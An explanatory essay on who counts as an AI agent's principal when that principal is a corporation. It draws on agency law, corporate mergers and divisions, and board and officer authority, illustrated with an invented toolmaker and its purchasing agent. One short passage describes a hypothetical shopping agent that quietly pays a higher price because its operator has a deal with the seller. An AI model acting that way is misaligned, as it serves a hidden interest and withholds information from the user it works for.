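# Organizations as AI principals and who speaks for a corporation

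## The question and the terms it needs

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions the agent should follow. The word comes from the law of agency, which governs brokers, employees and others who do business for someone else. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use it for whoever an AI system ought to serve. That is often one human, but it may also be a company. A company is an odd principal because it can't speak for itself, so every instruction an agent receives in the company's name comes from some human connected with it.

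Alder Tools Inc., an invented firm, is a Delaware company with three directors, a chief executive and a finance chief who may approve purchases of up to $250,000. Its AI purchasing agent compares suppliers, places orders and pays for them. The finance chief tells the agent to order $180,000 of tool steel before the supplier's price goes up. An hour later, one of the directors tells it not to buy any steel, because the company ought to be getting out of hand tools. The agent cannot obey both. Its job is to do what Alder wants, but it can ask Alder only by asking the finance chief, the director or somebody else like them.

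### The people in a corporation

A legal person is anything, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. The usual American reference on this is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* explains that the Restatement counts as persons individuals, government bodies, and any organization or other entity with the legal capacity to possess rights and incur obligations. The definition excludes animals and inanimate objects, however clever or useful they are.

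A corporation is a legal person that exists because a legal system provides for it. It can hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes this status as legal-fictional personhood. If the steel order goes through, Alder itself owes the supplier $180,000, not its finance chief or its owners.

Those owners are the shareholders, who elect the company's directors. The directors form the board, which has overall charge of the business. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. Officers, such as the chief executive and the finance chief, run the company from day to day, and employees work under them. The same human can hold several of these positions, as a founder often does. "Constituent" is a convenient word for any human through whom an organization acts, whatever their position.

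The positions matter because a corporation acts only through its constituents. Arbel and colleagues note that unless outsiders can identify particular humans as the corporation's agents, nobody can tell whether someone with authority has caused it to act. Alder's purchasing agent has a message from each of two constituents. Whether either message counts as Alder's instruction depends on the sender's authority, which comes in several kinds.

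### "Principal" in law, economics and AI

Lawyers use the word most strictly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition in full. Under that definition, agency arises when one person (the principal) manifests assent that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. The agent can also change the principal's legal position toward outsiders. For example, when Alder's finance chief signs for steel within the $250,000 limit, Alder must pay. Desai and Riedl describe legal agency as an extension of the principal's legal personality.

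The economic sense of agency is looser than the legal one in some ways and narrower in others. In a 1976 article that Powell quotes, Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined agency as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that involves some delegated decision-making. The law requires neither a contract nor a delegated decision. Economists are interested in the gap between what the principal wants and what the agent does, and in the expense of watching the agent. They call the total "agency costs."

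The economic and legal senses of "principal" differ even within the corporation. Economists commonly treat shareholders as principals and the people who run the company as their agents. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) points out that the Restatement's drafters rejected that description as a matter of law, writing that the relationship between shareholders and directors lacks the defining characteristics of "true agency." A purchasing agent that used the economic sense might try to work out what Alder's shareholders would like, whereas under the legal sense it would consider only what Alder itself wants.

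The word "principal" has no settled meaning in AI research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) uses "single human principal" for the person to whom developers align a system, and describes a common view that alignment means matching that person's preferences. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in a dissertation that Kolt quotes, treats the system's designer as the principal. For Arbel and colleagues, a human principal is the person behind an AI system's action, whom the law should be able to identify when something goes wrong.

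Several parties steer the same AI system, and their interests can conflict. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted anonymously to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, lists the trainer that produces the model, the host that configures it, the developer that adds further instructions, and the user who types a request. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 from one seller and $450 from another. It buys at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's $500 limit, and the user may never learn of the lower price.

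AI developers have handled instructions from multiple parties by ranking the parties. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to obey users and developers except in specified categories of case. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, explains that each instruction has an authority level and that higher levels prevail in a conflict. At Alder, though, the finance chief and the director might both write to the purchasing agent as users, and ranking users against developers would not determine whose instruction prevails.

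### Why an AI agent is usually not an agent in law

Alder's purchasing agent is an agent in the everyday and technical senses, but almost certainly not in American law. Legal agency requires two persons, and a program is not a person. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

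The mutual assent that creates an agency relationship is also missing because, as Desai and Riedl observe, software cannot consent to anything. The usual sanctions don't work on software either, since it has no money or liberty to lose. A human agent authorized to spend $100 who spends $150 may have to make up the difference, and a serious breach can bring worse penalties.

The firm that uses the tool can still be held responsible for what it does. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly indicated to a customer that a discount was available. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives," and in 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument. If Alder's purchasing agent ordered the wrong steel, Alder would find it hard to avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

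Not everyone accepts the rule. The drafters limited it with the words "at present," and Kolt, who describes it as the apparent consensus, notes that they cited only one article in support and left out earlier scholarship against it. Powell argues that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed steps, and that systems able to handle unforeseen events should count as persons under agency law. *Agents Aren't Agents*, by contrast, argues that even legal personhood would not make an AI system a suitable agent, because it must follow its trainers' and hosts' rules as well as its user's, while agency law expects undivided loyalty to one principal unless everyone concerned agrees otherwise.

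This dispute matters a good deal for liability but less for the purchasing agent's choice, since the system must act on one message, the other, or neither, whatever its legal status. So "agent" can still mean one who acts for a principal, and "AI agent" an AI system that takes actions for someone, without implying that the system is legally an agent.

### The worry about personal identity

Philosophers have found a difficulty even with human principals, which might look like the easy case, and that difficulty is why the corporate case is interesting.

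Alignment, in the sense of getting an AI system to do what its principal wants, is a relation between the system and the principal. *The self-unalignment problem* concludes from this that what alignment means in practice depends on the nature of the principal. Human beings live a long time and change as they age. An AI agent that manages someone's savings for thirty years takes its first instructions from a 30-year-old and hands over the proceeds to a 60-year-old. To claim that the agent served one principal throughout, one seems to need an account of what makes those two the same person.

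In philosophy, the persistence question is which conditions are necessary and sufficient for someone alive today to be the same individual as some earlier or later being, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. Psychological-continuity theorists answer that you are the future being who inherits your memories, beliefs and other mental features in the right way. Others say that you are whichever being has your body or is the same living organism. Anticriterialists deny that there is any informative condition.

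Psychological views of personal identity have been the most popular among specialists for about a century, but they are far from generally accepted. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, about 44 percent of those who answered the question on personal identity accepted or leaned toward a psychological view, 19 percent a biological view, and 15 percent a "further-fact" view, on which identity is something beyond bodily and mental continuity. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, and 32 percent gave some other answer. When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveler out of new matter, 35 percent thought the traveler survives and 40 percent thought the traveler dies.

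John Locke called "person" a forensic term, one that assigns actions and their merit to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* concludes from this that any account of identity over time has normative implications. Promises, debts, punishments and standing instructions to an agent all presuppose that the one who answers for them today is the one who acted before.

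Still, the worry is easy to overstate, because it tends to confuse questions of survival with questions of change. If someone's character alters greatly, we may say that she is "a different person" now, but we are assuming that she still exists. Much of what troubles AI researchers is change of this ordinary kind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), for instance, draws on two theories that Derek Parfit discussed. On the present-aim theory, people should act on the aims they have now, with no special weight for aims they will have later. On the self-interest theory, they should do what is best for them in the long run, even against their present wishes. An agent for the saver of thirty would behave quite differently under the two theories. Even a perfect account of persistence would not settle the choice between them, since both assume there is one person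 whose aims these are.

Parfit also argued that identity itself has no practical importance, and that we have reason to care instead about psychological continuity with some future being, whether or not that being is us. If he was right, an AI agent might serve a human for decades without anyone having solved the persistence question. His view is controversial, and it helps little when continuity itself is in doubt.

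### The argument from the corporation

A corporation seems to avoid these problems. A rule determines whether Alder is the company that signed last year's lease, so nobody needs a theory of memory or of organisms to answer that question. "Stipulated personhood" means being one person, and the same person over time, because a rule stipulates it. The argument under test is as follows.

1. An AI agent can serve a principal only if something settles who the principal is, now and later.
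2. Philosophers have not agreed on what settles this for human beings.
3. For a corporation, the law settles it by stipulation.
4. Lawyers, officers and employees serve corporations well enough, and they do it without a theory of identity.
5. Stipulation can therefore anchor a principal without a theory of identity.
6. If that holds for human agents, it should hold for AI agents too.

This argument is reconstructed from ideas that usually appear separately. Arbel and colleagues have published a similar proposal for an "algorithmic corporation," a legal person that humans would own and AI systems would run. They use the corporate form to identify the agent, so that the law can tell which AI did what, whereas the argument above uses it to identify the principal. They also rely less on stipulation than step 5 does. In their account, the law supplies the legal shell and a human owner, but the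 shell acquires coherent goals only because its AI managers have reason to share control with systems that share their goals, and because badly run shells lose their money and computing power.

Step 3 is the most secure. Powell reports the Restatement's position that an entity's capacity to be a principal depends on the legal regime under which it exists, so for a Delaware corporation the relevant law is Delaware corporate law. Some philosophers, known as conventionalists, think that convention plays some part even in the persistence of human beings. *Conventionalist Accounts of Personal Identity Over Time* (2024) surveys the varieties of this view. If they are right, Alder and its finance chief differ less in their dependence on convention than they appear to.

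Step 4 is an empirical claim, and "well enough" is a modest standard. It requires only that people who try to serve a company can usually tell what that involves, so it is compatible with managers padding their expenses and with the agency costs that economists measure. Step 6 extends the result from humans to machines, although the penalties that help deter misconduct by human agents do not apply to software.

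### Three questions about any principal

Alder's purchasing agent must determine who its principal is, who may speak for that principal, and what is good for the principal. When the principal is a competent adult, she usually speaks for herself, and her own view of what is good for her carries great weight. Identifying a corporation as the principal doesn't settle who may speak for it or what is good for it.

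The principal is Alder, not the finance chief, the director or any shareholder. Alder would still be the principal if all three directors resigned.

The two messages conflict over who may speak for Alder. The steel costs $180,000, which is within the finance chief's limit. The director is one of three board members, and the rules of authority determine whether one director can countermand an officer's order. Establishing that the purchasing agent serves Alder does not settle which message it should act on.

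What is good for Alder is a further question. The director may be right that hand tools have no future, in which case the finance chief's order is a poor use of $180,000 even if it is fully authorized. Good advice can also come from someone without authority. Step 5 of the argument concerns only who the principal is. The law can go further and specify who speaks for a corporation, but it can't make the steel a good purchase.

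## How law keeps a corporation the same person over time

The classic case on the corporation as a separate legal person is *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in November 1896 by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and usually cited by its 1897 report. Aron Salomon had sold his boot business to a company in which he held nearly all the shares. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that Salomon should cover its debts, but the Lords disagreed. According to the law firm Skrine's *Same but different*, Lord Macnaghten reasoned that a company is in law an entirely different person from its founding shareholders, and is neither their agent nor their trustee, even if the business carries on exactly as before.

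That separateness lets a company outlast everybody in it. Even if Alder's shareholders sell their shares or die, and its directors and staff all leave, Alder still owns its warehouse.

Other events change the company itself. Companies routinely merge and divide, as people do only in philosophers' thought experiments, and statutes determine the result.

### Merger

The Delaware Code's *Merger or consolidation of domestic corporations* allows two or more corporations to merge into any one of them or consolidate into a new corporation. Their boards must first approve an agreement. The parties to a merger can therefore choose which company survives, and it need not be the larger one or the buyer.

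Section 259 of the state's corporation law, *Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations following merger* (2025), sets out the consequences. Every merging company except the survivor ceases to exist as a separate company. The survivor takes over all their property and rights, and creditors can enforce the old debts against it as if it had incurred them itself. If Alder merged into a larger toolmaker while it still owed $180,000 for steel, Alder would no longer exist, but the supplier could collect from the toolmaker without a new contract.

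So the law gives every right and duty of the old company a new holder, without having to treat the two companies as identical. A treatise that the Delaware Court of Chancery quoted in *Great Hill Equity Partners IV v. SIG Growth Equity Fund I* (2013) describes this as "continuing the life, but not the separate identity, of the merged corporation." Someone who worked for Alder would know whom to work for next, though the new principal might have conflicting duties, because the surviving company takes on the duties of both. If the toolmaker had promised to buy all its steel from a rival supplier, it would have two sets of commitments to reconcile.

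Section 259 has a special rule for banks and trust companies, which often act as trustees, executors and guardians for other people. When a bank merges, those appointments pass automatically to the surviving company, but anyone with an interest, including the people the bank serves, can ask a court whether that company should keep the appointments.

### Conversion and division

A conversion changes a company's legal form or the place whose law governs it. The Texas *Business Organizations Code* requires the plan of conversion to state that the company "is continuing its existence" in the new form. A company that converts therefore remains the same person, unlike one that merges into another.

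A 2009 addition to the code lets a Texas company that converts into a foreign company of the same type continue to exist in Texas as well, as long as the foreign law permits it. One company then exists under the laws of two countries. If those laws put different people in charge, anyone serving the company would need to know which law to follow.

Texas law treats the division of a company as a kind of merger. According to the Texas Secretary of State's *Form 621*, one company can divide into two or more new ones, or it can survive alongside the new ones. The company adopts a plan that allocates its property and debts among the resulting companies. Each debt then belongs to the company that received it, and the others are generally not liable. Pending lawsuits can continue as if the division had not occurred. If the plan leaves out any property, the resulting companies own it jointly, and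 if it leaves out a debt, the creditor can pursue any of them. The law can therefore assign the property and debts without deciding which of the new companies is the old one.

Under the code, property that passes in a division does not count as transferred. A company can therefore use a division to get around some contract terms that restrict transfers, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling noted in *A Comparison of Divisive Merger Statutes in Delaware and Texas* (2018). Delaware's own division statute is much narrower. When it took effect in 2018, it covered limited liability companies but not corporations. To divide, Alder would probably first have to become a Texas company or merge into one.

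### Insolvency and dissolution

A bankrupt company is still the same company, but the people in charge may change, and so do the interests they must look after. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the board and managers generally stay in control, according to the law firm Cooley's *The Privilege Is All Mine*. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee replaces them. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court, quoting a congressional report, described these directors as "completely ousted." Their remaining job is to hand over the company's property and provide information.

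A bankruptcy trustee owes duties to both creditors and shareholders, but creditors come first. When there is too little money for shareholders to receive anything, only creditors benefit. Directors who stay on in Chapter 11 owe essentially the same duties as a trustee. Alder's three directors could keep their seats through a bankruptcy, but they would have to judge a steel purchase by its effect on creditors too.

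Dissolution ends a company, but not immediately. Under section 278 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a dissolved corporation continues for at least three years so that it can finish its lawsuits, pay its debts and distribute what remains to its shareholders, but it can't carry on its old business. After dissolution, Alder's purchasing agent could still pay for steel it had already bought, but couldn't order more to make tools.

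### Who inherits the company's lawyers

When control of a company changes, the lawyers its old managers confided in may now answer to someone else. This comes up most often with attorney-client privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. The privilege belongs to the company, but a person has to decide whether to assert it or give it up.

*Weintraub* arose from an investigation of Chicago Discount Commodity Brokers, whose officers were suspected of taking customers' money. Frank McGhee, its sole director, agreed to have a receiver appointed. The receiver, John Notz, put the company into bankruptcy and became its trustee. The Commission, which regulates commodity trading, then questioned the company's former lawyer, Gary Weintraub, who refused to answer 23 questions, citing the company's privilege. Notz waived the privilege, and McGhee, who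 was still formally a director, objected.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the trustee. Outside bankruptcy, new managers control the attorney-client privilege, even over what their predecessors told the company's lawyers. In this bankruptcy, the trustee did the managers' work. Leaving the privilege with the old directors would also have let them hide their own misconduct from the trustee, who was responsible for uncovering it. McGhee's side warned that managers would stop speaking frankly to company lawyers. The justices replied that managers of solvent companies run the same risk, since their successors can always waive the privilege. They declined to extend the ruling to individuals in bankruptcy, because an individual can act for himself and has no management for a trustee to replace.

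In *Great Hill*, a group of investors bought a company called Plimus in September 2011 through a merger that Plimus survived. A year later, the investors sued Plimus's former shareholders for fraud and told them that Plimus's computers still held messages about the deal between the shareholders and Plimus's lawyers. The shareholders claimed that the attorney-client privilege over those messages belonged to them.

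Chancellor Leo Strine held that the privilege over the messages belonged to Plimus, so the buyers now controlled it. He relied on the wording of section 259, under which "all" of a merging company's privileges pass to the survivor. The sellers argued that "privileges" here meant property rights, such as a right to use land. But they conceded that Plimus could use the same privilege to defend itself against an outsider, which was hard to reconcile with their claim that the privilege had not passed to the surviving company.

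New York's highest court had reached a different result in *Tekni-Plex* (1996). It held that privilege over a company's general business passes to the surviving company, while privilege over the merger negotiations stays with the sellers. The policy argument for that rule is serious, because people selling a company may hesitate to consult its lawyers if the buyer can later read the advice. Strine answered that only the legislature could make an exception to a clear statute. The outcome of such a dispute may therefore depend on which state's law applies.

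A contract can change the Delaware result. The Delaware Court of Chancery saw excerpts from three private deals whose contracts let the sellers keep the privilege over their negotiations. Such a clause may not be enough if the messages stay on the company's computers. In an earlier Delaware case, *Postorivo* (2008), sellers who had reserved the privilege by contract faced an argument that they had lost it by not keeping the records out of the buyer's hands.

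### Divisions that separate debts from assets

The most contested use of these rules is a division that puts a company's lawsuits in one new company and its business in another. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy. Lawyers call this the "Texas two-step."

Johnson & Johnson's consumer subsidiary faced more than 38,000 lawsuits over claims that its talc-based baby powder caused ovarian cancer. In October 2021, according to the federal appeals decision *In re LTL Management* (3d Cir. 2023), the subsidiary merged into a Texas company, which then divided in two and ceased to exist. One new company, soon renamed LTL Management, received the talc liabilities and a right to funding from its corporate relatives. The other received nearly all the productive business and merged into a holding company called Curahee, which then changed its name to Johnson & Johnson Consumer Inc. The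 company that customers and suppliers had known by that name no longer existed, so someone who relied on the name to identify the principal would have chosen the wrong legal person.

LTL filed for bankruptcy two days after the division. The Third Circuit dismissed the case because Chapter 11 is only for companies in financial distress, and LTL was not in distress because it had funding rights. The Congressional Research Service's *Third Circuit Dismisses Johnson & Johnson Bankruptcy and Novel Mass-Tort Approach* notes that the judges did not directly address whether the two-step itself was viable.

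The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, has been more accommodating. In 2019 the building-products maker CertainTeed moved its asbestos liabilities into a new company, DBMP, while a second new company took most of the business and promised unlimited funding for the claims. DBMP filed for bankruptcy, which automatically halted the lawsuits against it. In *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026), the Fourth Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a refusal to let three claimants proceed with their suits. The claimants complained that a wealthy business was using bankruptcy to delay payment and keep them from a jury. The majority noted that the funding agreement kept all of the old company's assets available to pay asbestos claims, but it expressly left open whether the maneuver was "appropriate or legal." According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Herlihy v. DBMP, LLC* (2026), the dissenting judge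 regarded the two-step as bad faith in itself.

The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. In June 2026 it declined to review the bankruptcy of Bestwall, the Georgia-Pacific unit behind the first two-step in 2017 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Passes on Georgia-Pacific Unit 'Two-Step' Bankruptcy*, 2026). Critics have again asked it to intervene, citing the appeals courts' disagreement over financial distress (Law360, *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step*).

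These disputes are more about fairness to creditors than about identity. Everyone involved can tell the companies apart and knows which one received the asbestos claims. The objection is that the old company's managers got to choose which company would receive them.

### Alder changes owners and divides

Suppose a buyer acquires Alder through a merger that Alder survives, as Plimus did. The purchasing agent still serves Alder, which is a different person from its new owner. An employee of the buyer who sends the agent an order speaks for Alder only if Alder has authorized that employee. If Alder had merged into the buyer instead, the agent would now serve the buyer.

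Alder's new managers can read the agent's records. Suppose that during the sale talks, the finance chief messaged the agent to have it calculate for Alder's lawyers how far a fall in steel prices would reduce the value of Alder's stock. If that message is privileged, Alder still holds the privilege, and the new managers could use the message in a lawsuit against the former shareholders. The sellers could have kept the privilege through a clause in the merger agreement. They would also have been wise to remove the message, and any notes the agent had made from it, from the agent's records before the sale closed.

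Two years later the new owner decides to separate the hand-tool business. Alder converts into a Texas company, and the agent still serves it. Alder then divides into a hand-tool company and a power-tool company and ceases to exist. Under the plan, the power-tool company gets the agent and its records, so the agent should now buy only for that company, whose managers may read the records. The hand-tool company gets an unpaid steel bill, and the supplier can generally collect only from that company, unless its contract with Alder made every successor liable.

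The software firm that licensed the agent to Alder might not want the power-tool company as a customer. A license term that forbids transfers may not help the firm, because a division does not count as a transfer. The firm would have needed a term that mentioned divisions.

A plan that left out the agent would cause more trouble, because the two companies would jointly own whatever rights Alder had in it and both could send it orders. Joint ownership does not rank one company's instructions above the other's, so the agent would be in the same position as when the finance chief and the director disagreed about steel, except that it would now have two principals. The plan could avoid this by giving each company its own copy of the agent, but each copy would start with records of both businesses' prices and suppliers unless the plan or a separate agreement divided those records.

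Who controls Alder's old messages with its lawyers is less certain after a division than after a merger. The court in *Great Hill* relied on the word "privileges" in Delaware's merger statute, but the Texas section on the effects of a division refers only to rights, title and interests in property. A court might decide that the privilege went with the business the messages concerned, or that both companies share it. To avoid this uncertainty, Alder's plan should name the company that controls the old messages and state whether the other may read them.

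## How authority passes from the board to officers and employees

An agent that knows which company it serves must also know whose instructions count as the company's. Corporate law gives the board the power to run the company. Agency law governs how that power passes to officers and employees, how far it extends, and when it ends.

### Shareholders and the board

Shareholders choose the directors but don't give orders themselves. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the holders of a majority of the shares can generally remove any director with or without cause, though they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. Some major transactions also require shareholders' consent, as *The Delaware Way* notes, but ordinary business decisions belong to the board. Someone who owned 60 percent of Alder and wanted it to stop buying steel could vote in new directors, but couldn't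 order the purchasing agent to stop.

Unless a company's own documents provide otherwise, a board can act at a meeting only if more than half of all the directors attend, and a majority of those present decides. At Alder, two of the three directors must attend. If all three attend, two votes are enough, and if only two attend, both must agree. Directors can meet by phone, but they can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically. So if two directors email the purchasing agent that they want the steel, the board has not decided anything, although the same two could have decided it on a properly called conference call.

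A director acting alone normally has no authority to give orders. In *New Boston Fire Insurance v. Upton*, an 1893 opinion from New Hampshire's highest court, Blodgett explained that directors hold their power jointly and can use it only as a board. Marden, one of the directors, therefore could not affect the company's rights by himself unless the other directors had authorized him or the company had held him out as its agent.

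Delaware law allows several exceptions, so the purchasing agent should check before ignoring a lone director. The board can set up a committee of one director and give it nearly all of the board's powers, though not the power to change the bylaws, which are the company's internal rules. The certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, can give one director more votes than the others or transfer the board's powers to somebody else. The bylaws can lower the quorum to a third of the directors, which at Alder would be one person.

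### Officers and employees

The board of a sizable company can't place every order itself, so it delegates. Delaware requires a corporation to have officers but leaves their titles and duties to the bylaws or a board resolution. The title "finance chief" therefore carries no fixed powers under the statute. Alder's finance chief can approve purchases of up to $250,000 because the board passed a resolution allowing this. One of the officers must keep a record of the board's meetings, and that record is the natural place to look for such a resolution.

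Officers in turn direct employees. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must obey lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal." The finance chief can give orders to Alder's buyers because Alder has designated the finance chief to do so, but the buyers still work for Alder. The finance chief can't authorize a buyer to spend $400,000, because Alder never gave the finance chief that power.

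An agent also needs actual or apparent authority to hand part of its job to a subagent, and it remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Kolt raises the same issue for AI agents, which may be able to hand tasks to people or other AI agents. If Alder's purchasing agent hired a second AI service to negotiate with suppliers, its authority to do so under the Restatement's approach would depend on whether Alder had allowed this, expressly or by implication.

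The finance chief's order for $180,000 of tool steel is within the limit the board set, and the director who wants to get out of hand tools has to persuade the board to countermand it. Until that happens, the purchasing agent should treat the finance chief's message as Alder's instruction.

### Actual authority

An agent has actual authority to take an action if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to do so, based on what the principal has communicated to it. An agent that suspects the principal would object does not have actual authority, even if the written instructions seem broad enough to allow the action.

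An agent has express authority to do what the principal has told them to do, and implied authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to that. Open Casebook's *Agency* gives the example of someone who must drive a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but not a gaming system.

An agent should read an instruction the way it knows the principal means it. If it doesn't know what the principal means, it should read the words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it knows about and its duty to the principal. If Alder's managers have always used "the usual steel" to mean one particular grade, the purchasing agent should buy that grade, even if the phrase means something else in the trade.

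Broad instructions leave more to interpretation. Kolt discusses an AI agent whose user tells it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't said which platforms it may use, what it may sell or when it must ask for consent. The agent has implied authority to take the necessary steps, but it couldn't reasonably conclude that the user wanted the money by any means.

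Positions can carry implied authority as well. In English law, a managing director can do whatever falls within the usual scope of that office, even without a formal appointment, according to the law firm Walker Morris' *Directors’ actual and apparent authority to bind company*. American courts reason similarly. In the Second Circuit's *Louis J. Gumpert v. the Bon Ami Company* (1958), Gumpert said that a director named Rosenberg had hired him, and argued that Rosenberg's positions on the board and its executive committee let Rosenberg do so. The judges recognized authority that comes with a position as a kind of actual authority, but found that Gumpert had not shown that Rosenberg's colleagues had left the hiring to Rosenberg. Rosenberg testified that he had merely told two of them that he was going to talk to Gumpert.

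A principal can revoke actual authority at any time, even after promising not to, with narrow exceptions such as powers given as security for a debt. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends, even if the principal says nothing, when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree to the action. Suppose the finance chief tells a purchasing agent to order steel for a workshop, and the workshop burns down before the agent places the order. The agent should not go ahead merely because nobody has canceled the instruction.

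### Apparent authority

Outsiders rarely see board resolutions. Apparent authority protects them when they reasonably believe that someone may act for a principal and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief that comes from the principal's conduct. The belief must be the agent's for actual authority and the outsider's for apparent authority.

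Suppose Alder's finance chief signs a $400,000 contract for steel with a supplier who has never heard of the $250,000 limit. The supplier can probably hold Alder to the contract, because Alder gave the finance chief that title and has honored every earlier order. Apparent authority ends only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the person has authority to act for the company. If Alder dismissed the finance chief without telling the supplier, a later order might therefore still bind Alder.

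People and systems inside the company can't rely on those appearances in the same way, because an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, notes in *Ratification* that an agent who oversteps breaches this duty even without realizing it, and that many agents who do so are simply mistaken. If the purchasing agent knows about the finance chief's limit and places the $400,000 order anyway, the supplier may have an enforceable contract, but the agent has still acted without Alder's authorization.

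The difference arises because insiders usually know more. A buyer in their first week at Alder who had never heard of the limit might reasonably believe the company wanted the finance chief's order carried out. That buyer would arguably have actual authority under the Restatement's definition. An AI agent with access to Alder's resolutions would seldom have the excuse of not knowing about the limit.

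British law protects outsiders more strongly than American law does. Section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* treats the directors' power to bind the company, or to authorize others to do so, as free of any limit in the company's constitution, in favor of anyone who deals with the company in good faith. Outsiders don't have to ask about such limits, and anyone who accuses them of bad faith must prove it. An outsider doesn't act in bad faith merely by knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers. Under American agency law, by contrast, an outsider who knows that an agent lacks actual authority can't rely on apparent authority.

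Directors who exceed their powers remain liable despite section 40, and shareholders can still go to court to stop an unauthorized act unless the company is already legally obliged to carry it out. Separate rules apply when the other party is one of the company's own directors. If Alder were British, section 40 would probably not help the steel supplier, because the finance chief's limit comes from a board resolution and not from the company's constitution. The supplier would still need to rely on the finance chief's apparent authority.

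### Ratification

A principal can also approve an unauthorized act after the fact. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the Restatement's definition of ratification, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another." The act then takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

DeMott explains that to ratify an act, the principal must know all the material facts and make clear which act it is approving. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared with the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund that the state bar keeps for such cases. The insurer that had paid for the settlement argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's money. The court refused to treat this as clear ratification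 because nothing in the paperwork indicated that taking the money would approve the settlement.

Silence can sometimes count as ratification, especially if the principal keeps the benefit of the deal. If Alder's board learned all about an unauthorized $400,000 steel order, and the company then accepted delivery and made tools from the steel, Alder would find it hard to deny having ratified the order.

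Ratification can let a principal see how an unauthorized deal turns out before deciding whether to be bound by it. If steel prices rose after the unauthorized order, Alder's board could approve it and keep the bargain. If prices fell, the board could decline, and Alder would not be bound unless the supplier could show apparent authority. DeMott regards this as a source of unfairness to outsiders, who may have turned down other deals because they thought they already had one.

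When a principal ratifies an agent's unauthorized act, the law tends to limit how far this releases the agent from the principal's claims, because the principal may have accepted a bad contract only to avoid a larger loss. An agent that expects the board to approve an order later still lacks authority to place it now, and should ask the board first.

### When "the Company" decides

Legal documents often give a power to "the Company" without naming who may use it. For many years, for example, Curtiss-Wright Corporation paid for the health care of some of its retired employees under a plan that "the Company" could amend at any time. In early 1983 it issued a new plan summary with a clause ending coverage for retirees once the facility where they had worked shut down. Later that year it announced that it would close its facility in Wood-Ridge, New Jersey, and an executive vice president wrote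 to the retirees that their benefits were ending.

The retirees sued. Federal law requires every benefit plan to have a procedure for amending it and for identifying who may do so. The lower courts held that "the Company" was too vague to meet that requirement, and the trial court ordered Curtiss-Wright to pay about $2.7 million in back benefits.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Curtiss-Wright Corp. v. Schoonejongen* (1995). Justice O'Connor acknowledged that only natural persons can make decisions, but wrote that corporate law provides "a ready-made set of rules" for determining who decides on a company's behalf. Nobody thinks a sales contract with "Company X" is meaningless because it doesn't name who at the company could agree to it. A plan that says "the Company" may amend it therefore has a valid amendment procedure.

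That left open whether the company had actually used the procedure. The clause was written mainly by the director of benefits and the company's labor lawyer, who both thought they were only clarifying the plan. It was unclear from the evidence who had authority to amend the plan, or whether those people had approved the clause. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide. If nobody with express or implied authority had approved the clause at the time, the court would have to consider whether a later act, such as the vice president's letters, had ratified it.

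O'Connor also considered the administrators of such plans, who receive company communications that conflict with the plan and need a way to tell which are genuine amendments. Alder's purchasing agent has much the same task. A company can make this easier by specifying who may decide, but it then loses some flexibility because it must keep to what it specified.

### Whose knowledge counts

Sometimes a case depends on what a company knew. Rules of attribution treat a human's act or knowledge as the company's, and the leading case on them involved a Hong Kong investment company called Meridian. In 1990 Koo, Meridian's chief investment officer, and Ng, another manager there, joined a fraudulent scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and pay for the takeover with that company's own money. The schemers needed funds until they gained control, so Koo and Ng misused their authority to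 trade and supplied money that Meridian managed for others. Meridian briefly held enough shares in the target that New Zealand law required it to give notice of its holding. It failed to do so because its board and managing director didn't know about the purchase.

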